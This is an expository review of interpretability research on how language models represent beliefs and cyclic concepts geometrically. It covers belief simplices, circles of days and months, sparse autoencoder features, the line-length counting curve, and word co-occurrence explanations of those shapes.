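Bayesian updating works through the tokens one at a time, whereas a layer of attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief a network could form under this restriction. It starts from the belief before any token and adds the separate effect of each token, as if that token were the only one:

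constrained belief = π + Σ (belief now, given only that token − π)

where π is the starting belief and the sum runs over all tokens so far.

In the two-state example, a single A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.24, and each further step multiplies this effect by 0.8. For the sequence A, A, B, the sum is 0.5 + 0.154 + 0.192 − 0.24 = 0.606, while the correct value is 0.547. For A, A, A, it is 1.086, which is too large to be a probability. A later layer has to correct these values.

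For Mess3, the effect of a token shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15, the attention to any token should fall to 55% of its previous value with each step. One-layer transformers behaved this way. After attention, their activity formed a fractal resembling the constrained beliefs, and after the following layer of ordinary hidden units, it formed the fractal of correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found both shapes using principal components, sometimes slightly rotated, rather than regression on the predicted shape, which makes their evidence harder to dismiss as a product of the fitting.

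The theory also predicts when a network needs more than one attention head (a set of attention weights). If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative and a token's effect changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern, but two heads that write in opposite directions can. In the experiments, networks with one head formed an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

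Piotrowski and colleagues had observed the decay of attention in trained networks before they assumed that attention computes the constrained belief. From this assumption they derived further relations among the network's vectors, most of which held. The predicted sign was wrong for the input vectors at the first two positions, and they can't explain why. The match was best when states emitted their own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. They have no formula for the correction that turns the constrained beliefs into the correct ones.

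### Processes with several parts

Realistic text depends on many hidden variables, and the number of possible combinations of their states grows very quickly with the number of variables. But if the variables are independent given the tokens, the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose there are two variables with two states each, and the first is in state 1 with probability 0.74 and the second with probability 0.6. The four combinations then have probabilities of 0.444, 0.296, 0.156 and 0.104, and a network can recover all four from 0.74 and 0.6.

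*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks use this lower-dimensional representation. The researchers ran five processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and merged the five outputs of each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token showed that it combined five outputs. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10.

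Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activity. By the same measure, a joint belief would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular planes. The main network had 120 dimensions, so it couldn't have held the full joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. Recurrent networks matched the prediction less consistently.

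The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Genuine tokens can't be reliably distinguished from random ones, so a predictor's beliefs about the parts become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavy noise they later expanded it. Shai and colleagues read this as a built-in preference for separate parts. Another possible explanation is that the networks learn the separate beliefs first because these reduce the loss most, much as the strongest frequencies are learned first in the work of Kunin and colleagues. Each part's belief also corresponds one to one with the probabilities of that part's next output, so this experiment doesn't show that networks represent more than they need to predict the next token.

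*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to two agents that react to each other's actions. It proves that the beliefs about the two agents stay separable if they start out separable. For example, with three hidden states per agent and two possible actions for one of the agents, separate beliefs need 7 dimensions and a joint belief needs 17. A linear map recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer with an R² of at least 0.992.

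They also tested whether the network uses these beliefs by replacing the part of the activity that encoded the belief about one agent with the values for a different history. On a scale where 0% is an edit with no effect and 100% is predictions as accurate as the unedited network's, this edit scored about 98%. The method didn't work for every process they tried. They proved that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, but this description may not save dimensions. Merging tokens into coarser categories can remove the saving.

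### When nobody knows the process

Nobody has written down the process that generates natural language. As Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, any set of token sequences can be treated as the output of a hidden Markov model if we allow infinitely many states. The theory therefore applies to any text, but it predicts no particular geometry until someone specifies the states. A realistic set of states would also need more dimensions than a network has, and the theory doesn't determine which distinctions the network should drop.

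One way around this problem is to give a language model text from a known process. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six openly available language models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear maps from the activity after that point recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

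The main model's vectors have 4,096 entries, and each map was fitted to only 1,000 positions, so it could fit those positions perfectly even if the vectors carried no information about the beliefs. Only the score on the other 4,000 positions is informative. Balcells and colleagues found that the beliefs could be estimated surprisingly well even from activity on sequences without long-range structure, probably because a belief depends mostly on the last few tokens. The comparison with next-token probabilities is more convincing. For two of the four families of processes, the activity carried more information about the beliefs than those probabilities could supply, while for Mess3 it carried no more, as the theory requires.

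When the researchers inserted a different belief into the later layers, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by that belief, while a random belief had no such effect. It remains unclear whether the additional information affects predictions beyond the next token. They also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

Beliefs about a continuous quantity can form a curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution in *The Shape of Beliefs*. As the mean varied, the model's activity moved along a curved path. They then shifted the activity in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Halfway, the model predicted numbers around 500, but with far too wide a spread.

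Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a single linear description is often inadequate, but their result is still compatible with the simplex. The midpoint of a straight line between two beliefs is an even mixture of them. If the two beliefs are distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 224, so it is much wider than a sharp belief with a mean of 500. Sharp beliefs about different means would therefore form a curve even inside a flat simplex.

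In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea steered its activity along one of eight unrelated feature directions, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same text. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only the difference of 0.08 comes from having learned the ring.

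Jerpelea also distinguishes the belief geometry, which describes the possible states of uncertainty about a variable, from the arrangement of the variable's values, such as a circle of months. To study this arrangement, he averaged the network's activity for each of the eight directions, using only text before the first change so that traces of a neighbouring direction couldn't create a ring. A ring in the correct order explained 38% of the variation among the averages, more than a ring in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is necessarily 2/7, or 29%, so the ring is detectable but weak.

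Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief simplices in the language model Gemma-2-9B as it read ordinary web text, whose generating process is unknown. He grouped the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model, and identified thirteen groups whose activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. In one group, the corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person.

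A group of features can fill a triangle without encoding a belief, for instance if each feature responds to a different kind of text. So Levinson tested whether position in the triangle predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test. None of three randomly assembled groups passed according to the reported values, but a caption says one did. The test is fairly easy to pass, because position in a triangle has two coordinates, and two unrelated useful features could together predict better than one.

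Pushing the model's activity towards a corner gave little evidence for or against the belief interpretation. Scores for changing the text as intended ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 for the real groups and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random ones. Levinson considers the interpretation unconfirmed, because a proper test would need texts with reliably labelled hidden states.

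## How are circles and other curved features found in language models?

Nobody can write down the process that generates natural language, so researchers who study language models usually find a shape first and explain it later. Some choose a concept, such as the days of the week, and look at how a model arranges its representations of them. Others run an algorithm over the model's activity and inspect what it finds. To test whether a model uses a shape, they change the activity and see how the output changes.

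### Starting from a concept

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, wrote sentence templates in which mainly one thing varied, such as the day, the temperature, someone's age or a colour. They ran the sentences through Meta's openly available language model Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the residual stream at layer 19 and plotted the vectors along their principal components. The days formed a circle, and the colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved the activity from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly.

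A more formal version of this search fits waves to the activity. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reduced each vector to its coordinates z along the first five principal components. They then looked for the matrix P, with two rows and five columns, that brings Pz as close as possible to

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

where a is the number of the day. If Monday is 0, Wednesday should land at (−0.22, 0.97). For months, 12 replaces 7. Engels and colleagues call P a circular probe. With only seven days, five coordinates are enough to fit a rough circle in almost any order, so a good fit is weak evidence on its own. However, the circle also appeared at many layers in a plain plot of the first two components, which involves no fitting to the calendar.

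The team tested three models on questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic. It does about as well as guessing, which would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. Yet it also arranges days and months in circles, so a model doesn't need to do calendar arithmetic to form them. Word statistics are another possible explanation for the circles.

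Engels and colleagues tested whether changing a point's position on the circle changes the answer in the two larger models. For a question about Monday, for example, they moved the point to Friday's position and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle to determine the day, it should then answer as if the question had been about Friday. In early layers, this edit shifted the scores of the two days' answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a question about the replacement day.

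Editing the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is biased towards the circle. When the researchers replaced the components, they left the rest of the vector in place, which could still encode the original day. The edits lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the question.

They also moved the point to positions across the plane, including inside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. In another test, phrases such as "very early on Monday" landed on Sunday's side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" landed on Tuesday's side. Positions between the seven days on the circle are therefore meaningful too.

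### Searching without a concept

Engels and colleagues also searched for such shapes without naming a concept in advance. Any two unrelated features span a plane, so they first needed a definition that excluded such pairs. They call a feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. A circle is not reducible, because its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one down to two values and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

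The search has five steps.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activity. It approximates each vector x by D·ReLU(Ex), where E is a learned matrix and the columns of D are the directions in its dictionary. A penalty keeps the number of active directions small.
2. Compute the cosine between every pair of dictionary directions, link the pairs above a threshold, and treat each linked group as a cluster. (The team also used a second clustering method.)
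3. Rebuild the activity from the directions in one cluster, leaving out inputs for which none of them is active.
4. Project the rebuilt vectors onto pairs of principal components and score how far the cloud of points resists being split into simpler features.
5. Inspect the clusters with the best scores.

The second step relies on how an SAE represents a circle. Two directions are enough to span the circle's plane, but both then have to be active at every point. In a toy test, an SAE with ten directions spread them around the circle and used only a few at a time, which lowered the sparsity penalty from 1.93 to 1.27. When ten directions are evenly spaced, adjacent ones have a cosine similarity of 0.81, so the clustering puts them in the same cluster.

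The fourth step uses two scores. The separability index measures how many bits of information one coordinate gives about the other, with the axes rotated to make this number as small as possible. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow straight band. A feature that can't be split should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

| Cloud of points | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
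|---|---|---|
| Synthetic feature, built to be irreducible | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| Days of the week in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Synthetic feature, built to be reducible | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The search found circles of days, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and of days and months in Mistral 7B. The first principal component usually encoded how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

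Engels and colleagues recognised the GPT-2 circles by eye, then checked how they scored. Among 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two scores differently put the months at 105th. So the algorithm shortens the list people have to look through, but it doesn't identify the circles by itself. The researchers don't know why they found so few shapes they could interpret. Language models may have few of them, or the method may miss shapes with more than two dimensions.

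The SAE plane from the unguided search also worked for editing the day. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in this plane brought the average difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circular probe (lower means a stronger effect). When the team applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.03. The unguided search therefore seems to have found a plane that the model uses across layers, whereas the probe had partly adapted to one layer.

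### Parallelograms, neighbourhoods and loops

Researchers also search for shapes other than circles, such as parallelograms. In older word-vector models, the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for parallelograms in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They calculated the difference between the vectors in every pair and clustered the results. If the relation between a country and its capital has a consistent direction, Vienna minus Austria and Bern minus Switzerland should fall into the same cluster.

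Their first search, among the directions of an SAE, found mostly noise. To find out why, they looked at the model's own activity in early layers, using word pairs whose relations they knew. The direction of greatest variation encoded word length, which distorted the parallelograms for pairs such as "Switzerland" and "Bern", whose lengths differ greatly. They removed such distracting directions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate known groups relative to the spread within each group. The parallelograms became much clearer. But this method requires knowing which pairs share a relation, so it can't replace an unguided search.

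Li and colleagues also looked for larger regions by grouping about 16,000 SAE features according to how often two features were active within the same 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents. Features in the same group tended to point in similar directions, far more than random directions would. For example, features for mathematics and computer code lay in one region. This result shows that related features lie near each other, but not how they are arranged within a region.

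Persistent homology detects loops and holes in a cloud of points. It links every pair of points within a chosen distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all linked, and repeats this as the distance gradually increases. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.52 apart, so a closed loop appears at that distance. At 1.73, months four steps apart become linked, and triangles such as January, May and September fill the hole. The loop persists from 0.52 to 1.73, a long range compared with the gaps between the points. Noise mostly creates loops that vanish soon after they appear, and *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) describes the method as a way to identify features that remain stable despite noise.

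*Hidden Holes* (2024) applies persistent homology to language models. It feeds sentences into a model, treats the activity in each layer as a cloud of points, and summarizes the holes in that cloud with a single measure called perforation, which it tracks during training. Persistent homology doesn't require choosing a concept in advance, and it can still detect a circle that has been stretched or dented. But it doesn't show what a loop represents, and perforation can't identify the loop for the months because it measures only the total amount of holes.

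### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

An SAE describes activity with straight directions, so Bhalla and colleagues asked how it represents something curved. They distinguish three cases.

| Case | How the SAE represents the curve |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same few directions are active everywhere on the curve and together span it |
| Shattering | Each stretch of the curve has its own directions, and different stretches share almost none |
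| Dilution | Many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group spans the whole curve |

An ideal decoder will provably recover a curve from k dictionary directions if those directions span the space that contains the curve, every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, and the reconstruction is accurate. For a circle in a plane, k is 2 and the cosine limit is 1/3. Directions packed closely around a circle exceed this limit. The proof also doesn't cover the simple encoder that a real sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses.

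One test used artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) captured the shapes best when it could use about four directions at a time. With fewer, it broke the shapes into pieces, and with more, it spread them across too many directions.

They then trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many features it took to rebuild each known curve. All the SAEs they analysed rebuilt the overall activity well, but on average, rebuilding a curve took far more features than the curve had dimensions, which is dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives temperature as an example. One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and neither reveals the scale that connects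 them. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others encoded the decade.

This is a problem for the clustering step of Engels and colleagues, which assumes that directions belonging to one shape are similar. Ten directions around a circle satisfy the assumption, but neighbours among four evenly spaced directions are perpendicular, so the clustering would separate them. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

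p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ), with each pair counted once

The constant hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together beyond what the other terms explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features that jointly span a curve should have positive values of J, and features that divide it among themselves should have negative ones. A large positive or negative value therefore suggests that two features belong to the same curve.

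In a comparison using three features each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three concepts most clearly, while the cosine between directions failed to separate them. The test used only nine features, and the cosine method did find the circles in GPT-2, but the result shows that a search by cosine can miss shapes.

When applied to the full dictionary, the Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a curve the researchers hadn't looked for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They still call the method a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once, which blurs the groups.

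### A curve that the model computes with

The clearest case of a language model using a curved shape comes from predicting line breaks in text with a fixed maximum line length, where the model has to predict a break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones for widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

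The model has to count the characters since the last line break. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix, that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. A linear probe could still read the count from the activity after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, so a linear probe's success doesn't reveal whether the counts lie along a straight line or a curve.

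A straight line would encode 150 counts poorly, because either neighbouring counts would lie too close together to tell apart or the vectors for large counts would have to be enormous. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between these two options, and the ring calculation explains its twists. Gurnee and colleagues started from a table in which each point on a ring is similar only to its near neighbours, and kept the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. On a ring, these are the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. A sum of so few waves can't fall to zero and stay there, so the similarity dips below zero and rises again further away. The model's count vectors showed the same ripples. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Chris Olah, a coauthor, had predicted such ripples before Liv Gorton observed them in an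 image-recognition network.

To decide when to break a line, the model compares the count with the line's width, which lies on a similar curve. In the residual stream, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Some attention heads rotate one curve onto the other with a small shift, so that the vectors for a width and a count slightly below it have a cosine close to 1. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so together they can distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone couldn't do.

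Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. A boundary computed from averages ranked real cases with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Edits confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of 50 characters and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Substituting a different count in those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

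Gurnee and colleagues found this mechanism using a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to that of an SAE. They had already tried probing and patching (replacing activity with activity from another prompt) but made little progress, in hindsight because they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. Ten of the dictionary's features each responded to a range of positions in the line, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. The researchers compare these features to place cells. Usually two were active at a time, and rebuilding the activity from all ten reproduced the curve with slight kinks. The features led the researchers to the right variable, position in the line, and averaging the activity at each position then revealed the curve.

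### Adding months as ordinary numbers

Language models also represent numbers periodically. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues, who found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who described a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and one straight direction that tracks the number's size. In such a code, 37 lies seven tenths of the way around the period-10 circle, two fifths of the way around the period-5 circle and halfway around the period-2 circle. The periods suit decimal notation, in which the last digit repeats every ten numbers.

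*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. It does not rotate around a circle of twelve months, as in the Clock, even though calendar questions resemble the modular addition that small networks solve with waves.

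They located the addition by learning small subspaces in which swapping the activity between two questions swaps one variable, such as the starting month. At the last token of the question, swapping the starting month worked nearly 100% of the time just before the hidden units of layer 18. Just after those units, success fell by about 80 percentage points, and the swap worked for the answer instead. The model had therefore combined the month and the offset in that layer. But circular probes found no circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25. The circle of months was present throughout at the token for the starting month, as in the work of Engels and colleagues.

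Feucht and colleagues next copied activity between different kinds of question. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. On the months task, they succeeded about as often as the unedited model answers correctly. Copying activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the expected number, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of these cases, and it never gave a month.

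The transfers gave 3 for one question and 15 for another, although the answer to both was March. This is strong evidence against rotation around a circle of twelve, where 3 and 15 would be the same point. The model's mistakes also fit ordinary addition. For offsets of up to one cycle, most mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, which requires an extra step after addition but makes no difference on a circle. Even when the model answered a month question wrongly, it had often computed the right sum. For questions such as twenty months after October, the transfer gave the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases.

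The addition itself does use waves. Feucht and colleagues fitted sines and cosines to the model's activity on ordinary sums and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these waves to change the model's answers to calendar questions, which they hadn't used for the fitting. The edits worked, but only at ten times the waves' normal strength, so the waves may not be the only thing controlling the answer.

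About 0.2% of the hidden units in layer 18, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the layer's other hidden units reduced it only to 86%. The 28 units fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without those two the model assigned more probability to neighbouring wrong answers. As in modular addition, combining several frequencies distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

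Engels and colleagues called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in the calendar tasks, but their edits show only that the models read the starting day or month from the circle, not that they add by moving around it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circle seems to identify the month, and a general mechanism for numbers does the addition. Theories of modular addition are right that a network can add with waves, but applying them to the calendar task would have given the wrong periods, because the model reuses a mechanism it learned for ordinary arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral could work differently. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

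### Hexagons in language models

There is no known report of a hexagonal, grid-cell-like code in a language model. The closest search, *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025), looked for units resembling place cells and border cells in Llama-3.1-8B as it steered an agent across a 5 × 5 grid of squares, described in six text formats. Some units tracked the agent's position under several formats, but none was tied to a single square under all six. The grid would in any case be too small to show a repeating hexagonal lattice.

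Existing theory gives limited guidance on where to look. The pattern-formation account of grid cells requires activity that can't be negative, but values in a residual stream can be. SAE features can't be negative, but a large SAE has far more features than most tasks have positions to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington found that place cells are the best code when units are that plentiful. An SAE may therefore turn any map of space into place-like features, as the line-counting dictionary did with positions in a line, even if the model's own code were periodic.

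## Why do the months lie on a circle?

Karkada and colleagues derive GPT-2's circle of months from a single statistic of the text, how often two words appear near each other. Calendar arithmetic can't explain the circle.

### From word counts to vectors

The proofs concern word embeddings, an older and much simpler kind of language model than the transformer. A program such as word2vec learns one vector for each word. During training, it turns the vectors of words that often appear together towards each other and pushes those of unrelated words apart. It ignores grammar, so the counts of word pairs determine what it learns.

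Let P(i, j) be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P(i) be the overall frequency of word i. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart and give closer pairs more weight. For unrelated words, P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j). The theory works with a table of the departures from this value:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

A pair that occurs as often as expected by chance has an entry of 0. A pair that occurs twice as often has 0.67, and one that occurs half as often has −0.67. All entries lie between −2 and 2. For moderate values, M is close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), a common measure of association called pointwise mutual information.

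Karkada and a different group of coauthors showed in 2025 that training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose inner products match M as closely as possible. If the vectors have d dimensions, the best choice uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These give each word its coordinates in the same way as for the compass points, so we can compute a word's vector from the counts without training. With enough dimensions, the geometry of the months depends only on the 12 × 12 block of M for pairs of months.

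### Twelve months as waves

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and February are as strongly associated as June and July. The months' coordinates are then sine and cosine waves over the year, as they are for any items on a ring. The height of each wave depends on how the association weakens as the months get further apart.

In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues measure time on a scale where a year has length 2, and let the association fall off as exp(−|t|/σ), where the constant σ sets how slowly it fades. They add up one such term for each possible gap, because "January" in a sentence about April may mean the January before or the one after. For many evenly spaced points, the wave with n cycles per year has a squared height of

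a² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

up to a factor that is the same for all waves. For σ = 0.5, each exponential term falls to 37% of its value every three months. The table gives the results of this formula and of the exact version for twelve points.

| Cycles per year | Squared height, many points | Height relative to first wave | Squared height, 12 months | Height relative to first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
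| 1 | 0.288 | 1 | 0.298 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.56 | 0.102 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.39 | 0.054 | 0.42 |

The sine and cosine with one cycle per year are the tallest waves, so they make up the first two principal components, and a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a circle. For twelve months and σ = 0.5, this circle accounts for only 56% of the spread. The waves with two cycles per year account for another 19% and bend the circle into a saddle, as in the compass example. Researchers had already seen this saddle in three-dimensional plots.

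To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of the 25,000 most frequent words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and estimated σ from the counts. The predicted circle matched both the word embeddings from this text and the activity of Google's Gemma 2 2B, judging by plots and tables of inner products. In a finer test, they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates traced the predicted curves.

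The exponential fits the counts well except for how often a month appears near itself. Raising or lowering all twelve of those entries equally adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. This keeps the waves in the same order but changes their relative heights, so the fitted σ alone can't determine the whole shape.

### Years, maps and linear probes

Years lie on a line, so the first and last years have neighbours on only one side, and the ring argument fails. But with the exponential, if we multiply a curve by the table of similarities, we can recover the curve from the result and its second derivative. An eigenvector's second derivative is therefore a negative multiple of the eigenvector, up to a constant offset, so the eigenvectors are again sine and cosine waves. The conditions at the two ends determine the frequencies, which are no longer whole numbers. For σ = 0.5, the first three waves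 complete 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 cycles between the first year and the last.

The first wave mostly separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotted together, they form a horseshoe. The word embeddings for 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those wars, which makes the war years statistically unlike other years. Gemma's vectors also had a pattern that the theory doesn't include. The vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because Gemma processes years digit by digit.

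Places on a map vary in two directions, and the theory again predicts that the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. The 48 contiguous American states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers had to calculate their patterns numerically. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma gave similar patterns. The researchers left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York.

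Slow waves also explain why linear probes work so well on dates and places. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear regression could recover the year of an event or the latitude of a city from a language model's activity. A probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a ring with many points, the best sum of the first R frequencies leaves at most 6/(π²R) of the variation in position unexplained. The actual share is 39% for one frequency, 24% for two and about 6% for ten. An open sequence is easier to fit because it has no jump from the last item back to the first. With σ = 0.5, the first wave alone explains 92% of the variation in the year.

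Karkada and colleagues tested this by training probes on the vectors of 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020 and evaluating them on 60 others. As they added components, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate, although the proof covers rings, not open sequences. A probe that can read dates from a language model is weak evidence that the model has a sophisticated grasp of time, because counts of word pairs are enough to make such a probe work.

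### The circle without month pairs

So far the explanation seems to depend on how often one month appears near another. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every month–month entry of M to zero, as if the months appeared together only as often as expected by chance. According to the simple theory, vectors with 25,000 dimensions would reproduce these zeros and the circle would disappear. But with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted associations. The team left "May" out when finding the principal components because the word has another meaning.

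The other words make up for the missing pairs. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the team's model, each word i has its own time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives them an association that depends only on the gap between their seasons. The symmetry that the first calculation assumed now follows from the model.

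Every seasonal word adds to the same few waves, so the eigenvalues of those waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month pairs changes only 144 of the 625 million entries of M. Since no entry can exceed 2, the deletion can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, it therefore barely changes the waves or the months' positions on them.

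In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This test is weaker than it looks because the team chose the seasonal words with a score that weights each month by its place in the calendar, so the words were bound to carry some information about the order. Adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly. That result and the test on the full vocabulary are better evidence because they involve no such selection.

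The deletion is also better evidence than a matching plot, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and checked the effect. The result shows that the circle doesn't require month pairs, and suggests that it comes from season, a property that many words share. But they changed a table of counts and recomputed word embeddings from it, rather than retraining a language model on text without month pairs.

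Words also differ in ways unrelated to season, such as gender or royalty. If season and these attributes affect word pairs independently, their effects multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Karkada and colleagues show that the seasonal waves and the other attributes then occupy perpendicular directions. The same set of vectors can therefore contain both a circle of months and the parallelogram formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen".

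### Chords

The ring is one case of a more general theorem by Storan and colleagues, which allows any group of moves in place of shifts along the calendar. They first repeated the months test on a smaller text of 17 million words. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.96 in the first four components, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. It was 0.90 before they separated the month May from the verb "may", which made up about five sixths of the word's occurrences.

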